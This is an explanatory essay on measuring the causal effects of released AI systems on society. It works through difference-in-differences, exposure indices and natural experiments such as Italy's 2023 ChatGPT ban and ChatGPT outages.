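# Measuring the causal effects of AI systems on society after release

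## What a causal effect of a released AI system is

The causal effect of a released AI system is the difference between what happened once people had access to it and what would have happened to the same people without it. Estimating this difference is a problem in causal inference, a field that statisticians, economists and epidemiologists developed to answer questions such as whether a drug works or how a minimum wage affects employment. For AI, the outcomes of interest include pay, hiring, news readership, mental health, accidents and security breaches. Tests before release leave most of these effects unknown. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that risks ultimately come from real use and depend on how a system interacts with people and society, so information gathered before release cannot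 fully predict them.

Once an AI system is public, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers therefore use quasi-experimental methods, which estimate causal effects without random assignment. Some use a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that gives some people access and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Others construct a comparison that resembles a natural experiment.

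### Two outcomes, one of them invisible

When an office clerk's employer switches on a chatbot, that event is the treatment. Y(1) is what the clerk earns a year later if the employer switches the chatbot on, and Y(0) is what the clerk earns a year later if the employer does not. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes, and the causal effect on this clerk is Y(1) − Y(0). If the clerk did get the chatbot, the payroll contains Y(1), and Y(0) is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the treatment.

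Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out this model, which he credited to Donald Rubin, and named the obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Even a developer with a log of every conversation has only one of the two outcomes for each user. Holland contrasts a light switch with a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Most people will assume that the room would still be dark if nobody had flipped the switch. The pupil, however, cannot go back and spend the year on the old programme. A labour market two years after a chatbot's release is much more like the pupil, because it cannot go through those two years again without the chatbot.

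Holland's statistical solution is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. This average is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over a population, and different people can supply the data for each mean. But the average doesn't show how the effect varies between people. If a chatbot raises the wellbeing of half its users by five points and lowers that of the other half by five, its average effect is zero, but anyone worried about safety would want to know about the users it harmed.

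An effect is also always relative to some alternative, and with AI the alternative keeps changing. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimated how adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, affected open-source software projects. Developers on the comparison projects may well have used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, and the paper acknowledges that its data generally cannot show the effect of Cursor compared with no AI. This means one product can have a small effect even if the technology as a whole has a large one.

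### Four numbers that are easy to mistake for an effect

A test score describes a model's outputs. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI in real settings, notes that most evaluation stops at these immediate outputs. It gives the example of psychological harm from over-reliance on chatbots, which builds up over many conversations rather than in any single answer. A benchmark doesn't record what happens in people's lives, so it has no Y(0), the outcome a person would have had without the system. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) calls the evaluation of a deployed model "an altogether different task, closer to causal inference".

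OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. We can't tell from that figure whether any of them is healthier, sicker or merely better informed as a result, because measuring an effect requires a comparison group and a user count doesn't include one. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites the figure, also measures an effect at a Chinese hospital. Patients with access to a chatbot before their appointment were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription than those without access.

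Regulators increasingly collect incident counts, but these don't measure a system's effect on harm because they leave out what would have happened without it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Such reports are useful for learning what can go wrong. Suppose, though, that driverless taxis have 40 crashes in a year, on trips where human drivers would have had 55. The incident count is 40, even though the taxis reduced crashes by 15. A count can also rise because more people use the system, or because a new law requires companies to report. Stein and colleagues favour incident reporting but want it to link incidents causally to the system's use, presumably for this sort of reason.

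A before-and-after change compares people with their own past, but it equals the system's effect only if the outcome would have stayed the same without the system. Over the months in which a popular system spreads, interest rates move, seasons change and rival products appear, and the before-and-after change includes any effects these have on the outcome.

### Why non-users are a poor stand-in for users

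Comparing users with non-users, rather than with their own past, can also mislead, because the two groups may have differed before the system was released. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) links a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, taken about a year after ChatGPT's launch, to official registers of pay and employment. Forty-one percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for work, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have done so. The users were younger and less experienced than the non-users, and they had earned slightly more before ChatGPT arrived.

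If an analyst compares the two groups' pay in 2024 and finds that the users earn more, some or possibly all of that gap already existed in 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard think that more able workers were more likely to take up the tool, and ability raises pay with or without a chatbot. Ability is therefore a confounder, which means it influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome, and can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Confounders can also bias a comparison in opposite directions. Young workers tend to earn less, which hides part of the ability difference, and the association between earnings and ChatGPT use in the Danish data nearly quadruples once the regression accounts for age, experience, wealth and sex. Guessing the direction of the bias in advance is therefore risky.

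In the notation above, the raw gap between users and non-users splits into two parts:

raw gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + { E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] }

The vertical bar means "among". The term before the braces is the average effect on users. The term in braces is the difference that would have existed between the groups if nobody had used the system. Holland derives the same split for when the effect is equal for everyone, and notes that the term in braces is not zero in general. A larger sample makes the estimate of the raw gap more precise but does not reduce the term in braces.

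Intensity of use causes the same problem as use itself. On one online shopping platform, 6.1% of users had adopted its AI assistant by July 2025, and they spent more than twice as many minutes logged in as everyone else. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) observes that heavy users of the platform come across the button that opens the assistant more often. At least part of the association may therefore arise because time on the platform leads people to use the assistant.

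### What randomisation solves, and why it is rarely on offer

If a coin toss decides who gets access, the term in braces is zero on average. The toss is unrelated to age, ability or anything else about a person, including Y(0), so the outcomes of the group without access differ only by chance from those the other group would have had without access.

Chen and colleagues ran a month-long hospital experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Among patients booked with the same physicians, a random half could consult a chatbot before their visit. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, and it recommended diagnostic tests freely. In line with this advice, access to the chatbot cut the share of patients with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7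 percentage points, from 23%.

Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. The 4.6-point fall is an effect of access, the average effect of offering people a system whether or not they use it, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer made no difference to the 83% who ignored it, the entire fall came from the 17% who used it, and dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives an average effect of about 27 points for them. This is an effect on the treated, the average effect on those who received or used the system. The 4.6 points are relevant to a hospital manager deciding whether to offer the chatbot. The 27 points are more relevant to someone asking how the advice affects a person who reads it, but they apply only to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot. Those patients were younger, more often male, more often employed and more often on a first visit, so a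 hospital that made the chatbot compulsory should not expect prescriptions to fall by 27 points.

Experiments like this require someone to withhold the system, which hardly anyone can do after a public release. People assigned to the group without it can use a rival product on their phones or decline to take part. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with programmers. In early 2025, it had randomly decided for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. It began a new round in August 2025, which eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, more developers were turning the study down because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they were leaving some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and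 one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The raw results of the new round suggested a speedup of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, with both confidence intervals including zero. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those for which AI helps most, but it regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much larger. The random assignment was sound, but some developers were unwilling to take part or to submit certain tasks under it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made recruitment harder.

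### A difference-in-differences by hand

When treatment isn't randomly assigned, the most common approach is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". It takes the change in the treated group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose an AI system becomes available in one region but not another, and a consumer office in each region counts the complaints it receives each month.

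| | Before | After | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the system | 100 | 130 | +30 | +30% |
| Region without it | 80 | 96 | +16 | +20% |
| Difference | 20 | 34 | **+14** | **+10 points** |

Comparing the region with the system before and after release would attribute 30 complaints to the system, and comparing the two regions after release would attribute 34. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the system, complaints in that region would have risen by 16, as they did in the other region. The counterfactual is then 100 + 16 = 116 complaints, and the estimated effect is 130 − 116 = 14. This is an effect of access to the system, since the count covers all residents, including those who never open it.

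The estimate depends on the 116, which nobody observed. That figure rests on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. The assumption allows the regions to start at different levels, so the 20 extra complaints in one region don't matter. It fails if something else affects complaints in only one region. If the region with the system also introduced an online complaint form that year, the form could account for all 14. He and colleagues write that a direct test of the assumption "would need a time machine". Researchers can use a pre-trend test to check whether the groups moved together before the treatment, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

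Using the percentage column gives a different estimate. If complaints would have grown by the same percentage in both regions without the system, the counterfactual is 100 × 1.2 = 120 and the effect is 10 complaints, an increase of about 8%. Parallel trends in levels imply a counterfactual of 116 instead, so the two assumptions cannot both hold here. Under either assumption, the system increased complaints. But if the region with the system had reached only 118, the estimated effect would be +2 complaints assuming parallel trends in levels and −2 complaints assuming parallel trends in percentages, so whether the system looked harmful would depend on the choice of scale.

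*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that this problem is general: if the assumption holds for an outcome in levels, it will usually not hold for its logarithm, the scale on which equal steps are equal proportions. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the scale does not matter in only three cases: treatment is as good as random, the distribution of outcomes would have stayed the same over time without treatment, or the population is a mixture of people for whom one or the other is true. These conditions are demanding, and in the first two cases a single comparison, across groups or across time, would have been enough. They can still be used as a check. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied them to American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015, the conditions implied that, without the increases,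 a negative number of people would have held jobs at roughly $5 to $7 an hour. This is impossible, so the scale did matter in that case, and anyone using the comparison would have to defend the scale they chose.

Researchers studying AI make this choice too, often in passing. He et al. compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not, and took logarithms of all outcomes, partly because a few projects are much larger than the rest. They estimate that adoption raised the number of lines added by about 29% and code complexity by about 42%. Both estimates assume that, without Cursor, the adopters' outcomes would have changed by the same percentage as the non-adopters'. That seems reasonable for projects of such different sizes, but if it is wrong, the estimates may be wrong too.

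Some methodologists prefer not to call these designs quasi-experimental. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that the label makes studies seem more credible than difference-in-differences generally justifies. This objection has some merit, because a difference-in-differences estimate can be calculated from any four numbers, but whether it is meaningful depends on why one group got the system and the other did not.

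### The order of work

Studies of released systems follow much the same steps, and a mistake in an early step is hard to fix later. Researchers first define the treatment, the outcome and the people on whom they want to measure the effect, which includes deciding who counts as exposed to AI. Then they look for a comparison that can stand in for the counterfactual. Next they estimate the effect, by simple subtraction as above or, where a system reaches different groups at different dates, with estimators designed for a staggered rollout. They then use pre-trend tests and other checks to find out whether something other than the system could have produced the result. The estimate is fit for use only after these checks, when someone has to decide whether 14 extra complaints a month, or 10, are reason enough to change the system or withdraw it.

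## Defining the treatment and measuring who was exposed

In a study of "the effect of ChatGPT on office work", the treatment could be OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, an employer's decision to pay for it, or a clerk's decision to open it. Each event has its own counterfactual, so an estimate for one may be wrong for another.

| Treatment | Question it answers | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | What changed because the system became available? | Nobody has the system |
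| Access | What does offering the system to these people do? | They do not get the offer |
| Adoption by a firm | What happens to a firm that starts using it? | The firm carries on without it |
| Intensity of use | What does using it more do? | The same people use it less |
| Replacement of a model | What does the newer model change? | People keep using the older one |

The effect of a release is the broadest of these because it includes effects on people who never use the system, such as a translator whose clients now use a chatbot. But a public release leaves few people without access, so researchers often compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little. This comparison doesn't capture any effect that the release had equally on both groups.

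A firm that adopts AI tools usually makes other changes at the same time, such as retraining its staff or reorganising its teams. These changes are part of the treatment if the firm made them because of AI, but they are confounders if it would have made them anyway.

A developer deciding whether to release a new model is often choosing between that model and its predecessor, so the effect of replacing one with the other matters a lot for safety decisions, but it is hard to isolate. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found that the share of AI-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, rose sharply after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and a second generation of language models. New models therefore seem to increase AI use, but the study does not estimate each model's effect on programmers' output. Any estimate that spans several years also averages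 over several models, even if the product kept its name.

### Exposure indices

Researchers often have no record of who used AI, so they use an AI exposure index, which scores occupations by how much AI could do or assist with their tasks. The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, links ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities and scores each occupation by the abilities it requires. In 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock instead had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. Both indices describe what AI could do in a job, so a worker in a highly exposed occupation may never have used AI.

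The indices often agree. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between AIOE and a measure of exposure to language models, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares 11 indices and finds general agreement, but also a second dimension that separates AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. Its own index of how much AI could help correlates at 0.85 with one version of the Eloundou scores, but at only 0.21 with the version that counts only direct automation.

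*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) shows how much the number of workers counted as exposed can depend on a single choice within an index. The main Eloundou measure gives a task full credit if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and half credit if the chatbot would also need additional software or the ability to interpret images. On this measure, 36.2 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The number falls to 5.5 million if tasks that need these additions get no credit, and rises to 74.1 million if they get full credit.

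Mouchel and colleagues also had seven language models re-rate nearly 19,000 tasks using recent news and research, and weighted these ratings to fit data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The new ratings give 8.6 million exposed workers when tasks that need something extra get no credit, 30.1 million when they get half credit, and 45.0 million when they get full credit. The first figure is higher than under the old index, and the other two are lower. Scores for individual occupations also change a lot, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and market research analysts rising from 0.50 to 0.89.

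The paper describes how much credit to give software that did not yet exist as a choice that no data can settle. That seems right for an index meant to guide retraining policy. But in a study of AI's past effects on employment, the case for giving such software little credit is stronger, because it could have mattered only through employers' expectations.

Changing the index can also change a causal estimate, even when the two indices broadly agree on which occupations are exposed. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compared US pay in highly exposed and barely exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Using AIOE, it found that the pay gain from an extra year of schooling, which started at 7.5 log points (roughly, percentage points), fell by 0.55 in exposed occupations relative to the others. This result held up with the Eloundou scores, which gave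 a fall of 0.42. The result for early careers largely did not. With AIOE, the gain from another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers about three years out of education, but this rise was much weaker with the Eloundou scores.

### Measures of actual use

Surveys ask about use directly, but the answers depend on the wording and on who gives them. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. An analyst who dated each firm's adoption by its first "yes" would mistake the effect of the new wording for a wave of adoption.

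Firms and workers also report different rates of AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, some presumably without their employer knowing. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, so few occupations can serve as an untreated comparison.

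Linking a survey to payroll records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, gives accurate pay data but still relies on workers to report their own AI use. Spending records, such as those of the corporate card company Ramp, show when a firm began paying for AI, but they miss free accounts and tools that employees buy privately, and a subscription may go unused. Job advertisements that mention AI skills identify firms that are hiring specialists, but not firms that only buy a chatbot. They are especially unreliable when hiring is the outcome, because a firm that stops hiring also stops advertising and so looks like a non-adopter.

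Browsing panels record people's behaviour instead of asking about it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) found that 16.3% of US households in its panel had ever visited ChatGPT by the end of 2024. In a 2024 survey, about a third of respondents had used generative AI outside work. The survey covered every generative AI product, which explains part of the gap, but the panel also covers only home computers, so it misses use on phones.

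Provider logs record the use of one company's product precisely but omit the use of its rivals' products. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to Anthropic's data show any measured use of Claude. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, or that people use another product. Anthropic also assigns a zero to any task classed as unexposed in the Eloundou ratings, so its measure is not an independent check on those ratings.

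Researchers can look for traces of AI use in text or code. Daniotti et al. trained a classifier on Python functions written by people, mostly from 2018, and on AI-written versions of them. Given one of each, the classifier scores the AI-written function higher about 96% of the time. It labelled 29% of American programmers' functions as AI-written by the end of 2024. The share of a programmer's functions labelled as AI-written measures how intensively they use AI. Daniotti et al. compared the same programmers in different quarters and found that going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits, the batches of changes that programmers submit. This comparison removes fixed differences between programmers, but someone who takes on a large new project may both use more AI and submit more code, so AI may not have caused all of the 3.6% increase.

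Detectors make mistakes, and their error rate can change over time. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of AI-assisted text in consumer complaints about financial companies. The estimate was 1.5% even before ChatGPT existed, then rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Either few people started using AI in that last year, or newer models produce text that the method misses.

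### From the effect of access to the effect on users

In the hospital experiment, dividing the effect of access by the share of patients who used the chatbot gave the effect on users. To see why this works, suppose an employer gives an AI tool to 100 randomly chosen workers, and their output rises by 6% relative to a similar group without it. Sixty of them use the tool. If each worker would otherwise have produced 100 units, the group as a whole produces 600 extra units. If the 40 non-users produced none of these, the 60 users produced 10 extra units each, a gain of 10%. In general:

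effect on users = effect of access ÷ (share using it with access − share using it without access)

Here the estimated effect of using the tool is 6% ÷ (0.60 − 0) = 10%. If 20% of the comparison group had used a similar tool on their phones, the offer would have changed the behaviour of only 40% of workers, and the estimate would be 6% ÷ 0.40 = 15%. The estimate applies only to people who use the tool if they are offered it and not otherwise. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (2015) calls these people compliers and the average effect on them the local average treatment effect.

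Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, list four assumptions behind this division:

- The offer is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, which random assignment ensures.
- The offer changes how much people use the tool.
- The offer affects outcomes only through use.
- The offer makes nobody less likely to use the tool.

One worker's access must also leave the comparison group's outcomes unchanged.

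Their study covers 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On an average day, an agent with access used suggestions in 28.7% of chats, and 17.9% of these agents never used any.

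| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customer returns with same problem within three days | no significant change | no significant change |

The 27.6% is almost exactly 7.9% divided by 0.287. It is the estimated effect of going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. Only 6.2% of agents with access made that change, so the estimate is largely an extrapolation. The same calculation extrapolates further for the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings. Access lowered their ratings by 0.28 points, but they used suggestions in only 18.3% of chats, so the estimated effect of using them in every chat is a fall of 1.5 points, from about 4.0 to 2.5. The 0.28 is the measured effect of offering the assistant.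 Getting from there to 1.5 requires assuming that each additional chat with AI does as much damage as the first few.

Ni and colleagues tested whether access alone had an effect by looking at agents who had the assistant but never used a suggestion, and found no significant effect on the main outcomes. This supports the third assumption but doesn't establish it for agents who used suggestions occasionally. An agent who reads the suggested diagnosis and then types a reply from scratch counts as not having used the assistant. If that was common, the assistant helped in more chats than the records show, and its effect per chat is smaller than 27.6%.

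### When the records mislabel users

Most measures of AI use misclassify some users as non-users, which usually biases the estimated effect towards zero. Suppose AI raises every user's output by 10%. A survey labels some people as users, of whom 80% actually use AI, and others as non-users, of whom 30% use it without admitting it. Average output then rises by 8% in the first group and 3% in the second, so difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 5%, half the true effect. The estimate equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between the groups' actual rates of use, here 0.8 − 0.3.

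If a third of the households in the browsing panel had really used AI by the end of 2024, about a fifth of the apparent non-users would be users, and a simple comparison would understate the effect by about a fifth. Using a Wikipedia language edition as a proxy for a country creates the same kind of error, since its readers may live elsewhere. Daniotti et al. think measurement error helps explain why their estimate of 3.6% is below the 6.0% to 15.7% that experiments imply for the same amount of AI use. Their estimates rise substantially when they correct for this error.

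The error can also reverse the sign of the estimate. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, show that the effect on hidden users enters the estimate with a minus sign. Suppose AI raises output by 2% for open users and 10% for hidden users, who make up 30% of the apparent non-users. The estimate is then 2% − (30% × 10%) = −1%, so AI appears to reduce output even though it raised output for both groups of users.

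Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, add that parallel trends can hold between real users and non-users but fail between the groups in the data. This happens when the labelling errors are related to how outcomes would have changed without treatment. For example, if adoption is measured by job advertisements for AI skills, a firm that adopts AI but stops hiring because its sales have collapsed counts as a non-adopter. Its lost hires then lower the average for non-adopters, which makes the effect of adoption on jobs look better than it is.

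Undercounting users also inflates estimates of the effect of use when they are calculated from the effect of access. If 60% of workers use a tool but only 40% admit it, dividing a 6% effect of access by the share of users gives a 15% effect on users instead of 10%. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) found this kind of overestimate in data with misreported education. The household study by Blank and colleagues may have the same problem. They used browsing habits from 2021 to predict who would adopt ChatGPT, and estimated that adoption raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, or more than fourfold. If some of the predicted adoption happened on phones, the true effect is probably smaller. Denteh and Kédagni recommend publishing the usual estimate together with the range of effects that plausible rates of mislabelling would allow.

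## Finding a comparison group when a system is released to everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day in November 2022. Because the release wasn't staggered by region, researchers can't use regions still waiting for access to estimate what would have happened over the same months without it. They look instead for people who later lost access or whom a rule excluded.

| Source of variation | Example | What must be true |
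|---|---|---|
| Ban | Italy blocks ChatGPT in spring 2023 | The government did not act because of the outcome, nothing else changed in that country at the time, and people really stopped using the system |
| Outage | ChatGPT fails for two hours | The failure had nothing to do with what its users were doing |
| Eligibility threshold | Maintainers of popular software projects get GitHub Copilot free | People just above and just below the cut-off are alike, and nothing else changes there |
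| Exclusion rule | A minimum age, or a country without service | Those excluded would otherwise have changed as much as those admitted |
| Forced withdrawal | Anthropic suspends two models in June 2026 | Users of the withdrawn model would otherwise have changed as much as users of other models |

A company can also create a comparison group by launching the system in one country before another, as happened with AI search, or by withholding it from a randomly chosen group of users.

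### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the same day. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and allowing people to object to the use of their data for training. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains why this makes a good natural experiment. The regulator acted because of privacy rather than ChatGPT's effects on the economy, it gave no warning, and many Italians already used the tool. Since the treatment is a loss of access, a fall in output during the ban would suggest that ChatGPT had been raising it.

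Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. This figure measures only the chance that a developer publishes a release, a packaged version of a program that other people can install. Among users who list an employer or other organisation, the ban lowered this chance by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4% a day. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall, and users who list no organisation showed no clear change on any measure. Of eight estimates for those two days, only this one was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would still give at least one false positive about a third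 of the time, so the 50% figure is weak evidence that the ban reduced output.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. They found no significant overall change in output. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of any output rose by about 10% in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users showed no systematic change in overall output, though they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced users fail to notice ChatGPT's mistakes and lose time to them, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT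 was simply a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and calculated each user's weekly total of new projects, code submissions and proposed changes. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban, relative to the other two countries, and returned to its earlier level afterwards. They report the result as a 6.4% gain from access. Novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, produced 15.2% less during the ban, while the output of more experienced users did not change significantly.

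| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | first two working days, then the next three | first four working days | all four weeks |
| Outcome | publishing a release | any productive activity that day | amount of activity per week |
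| Overall effect of the ban | −50%, affiliated users only | no significant change | −6.4% |
| Effect on beginners | not comparable | about +10% at first | −15.2% |

### Why the three studies disagree

The first study differs from the others mainly in its outcome, software releases. These are rare, and a developer who loses a day to the ban may publish on Wednesday instead of Monday without producing any less code.

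The disagreement between the two larger studies is harder to explain, because the difference in their time windows can't fully account for it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied are too few, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. But Bonabi and colleagues also publish weekly estimates, and activity was already down by 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which includes those four days.

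The choice of outcome measure may matter more. Italian users averaged about six contributions a week with a standard deviation of 17, so a few very active developers have a lot of influence on a total, while a yes-or-no measure counts everyone equally. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count activities instead, and also when they drop any one of their comparison countries. One team defines beginners as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter, but this difference seems too small to turn a gain into a loss. Someone would have to run both analyses on the same users to settle the matter.

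Another result from Bonabi and colleagues is a reason for caution. Code reviews, bug reports and discussions did not change significantly during the ban, but relative to the comparison countries, they were 9.6% higher in the four weeks after the ban than before it. Developers had ChatGPT in both periods, so the effect of access should be about zero. The team suggests that ChatGPT freed up time that developers then spent helping others. It is at least as likely that something else changed in Italy in May, and if so, something other than the ban could have changed in April too.

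The confidence intervals of the two larger studies together range from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 9% in overall output. The ban therefore probably had no dramatic effect on Italian programmers as a group, but it is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

The teams also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues write that both launched in Europe only later, and Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's launch there to July 2023. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs of switching to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages it supported with projects in other languages. Activity fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. Switching would produce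 a smaller fall in the supported languages, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

### Measuring evasion with a synthetic control

Italians could also get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, or with Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky needed a different method to measure how many did, because they had only one figure per country per day and only one country had a ban.

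A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated places, chosen to resemble the treated place before the treatment. Suppose that in the two weeks before a ban in Italy, an index of interest in VPNs is 50 and then 54 in Italy, 40 and 42 in country A, and 60 and 66 in country B. Neither country matches Italy, but an equally weighted average of the two does. After the ban, the index is 44 in A and 68 in B, so the synthetic Italy is at 56. If the real Italy is at 70, the estimated effect is 14 points. Researchers often then repeat the exercise for each untreated country, as though it had imposed the ban. If many of those countries show gaps as large as 14, the Italian gap is weak evidence that the ban had an effect.

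The method works only if the mix of countries would have kept tracking Italy without the ban and if the ban did not affect those countries. A match is more convincing when it holds over a long period before the ban, because with many countries and few dates some mix will fit by luck. Kreitmeir and Raschky had about three weeks of working days before the ban. They used a generalised version of the method, which estimates shocks common to all EU countries and how strongly each country responds to them. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points above the estimated counterfactual, on a scale from 0 to 100. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher over the week.

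Users who evade the ban still have ChatGPT, which pulls the effect estimated from GitHub data towards zero. Setting up a VPN also takes time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the brief drop in releases to this in their first paper. A fall in output might therefore reflect the time spent getting around the ban rather than the value of ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues consider only the bias towards zero, which they check for by re-estimating the effect for the first week alone. They assume that few people had a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs jumped that week.

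### What investors made of the ban

Bertomeu and colleagues used the same ban to study share prices. They scored each firm's exposure by how much of its employees' work generative AI could do or assist, and used similar firms elsewhere in Europe as a comparison. More exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their market value during the ban relative to less exposed ones, and smaller and newer firms lost more. As a check, the researchers looked at August 2022, when the credit rating agency Moody's gave Italy a negative outlook. The more exposed firms did not show a similar loss then, so they don't seem to lose more than other firms whenever there is bad news about Italy.

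The 9% is too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. If investors value a firm at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should lower its value by only about 0.6%. Prices also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence in these firms' long-run prospects, perhaps because investors expected more regulation. If so, the effect on prices came as much from news about Italian policy as from the loss of access. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, which fits a shift in value between firms at least as well as a loss to the economy.

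### Outages

When ChatGPT fails, everyone loses access at once, usually for a few hours. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading volume falls during such outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the study covers eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage and was sharper for companies that had released news that day, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

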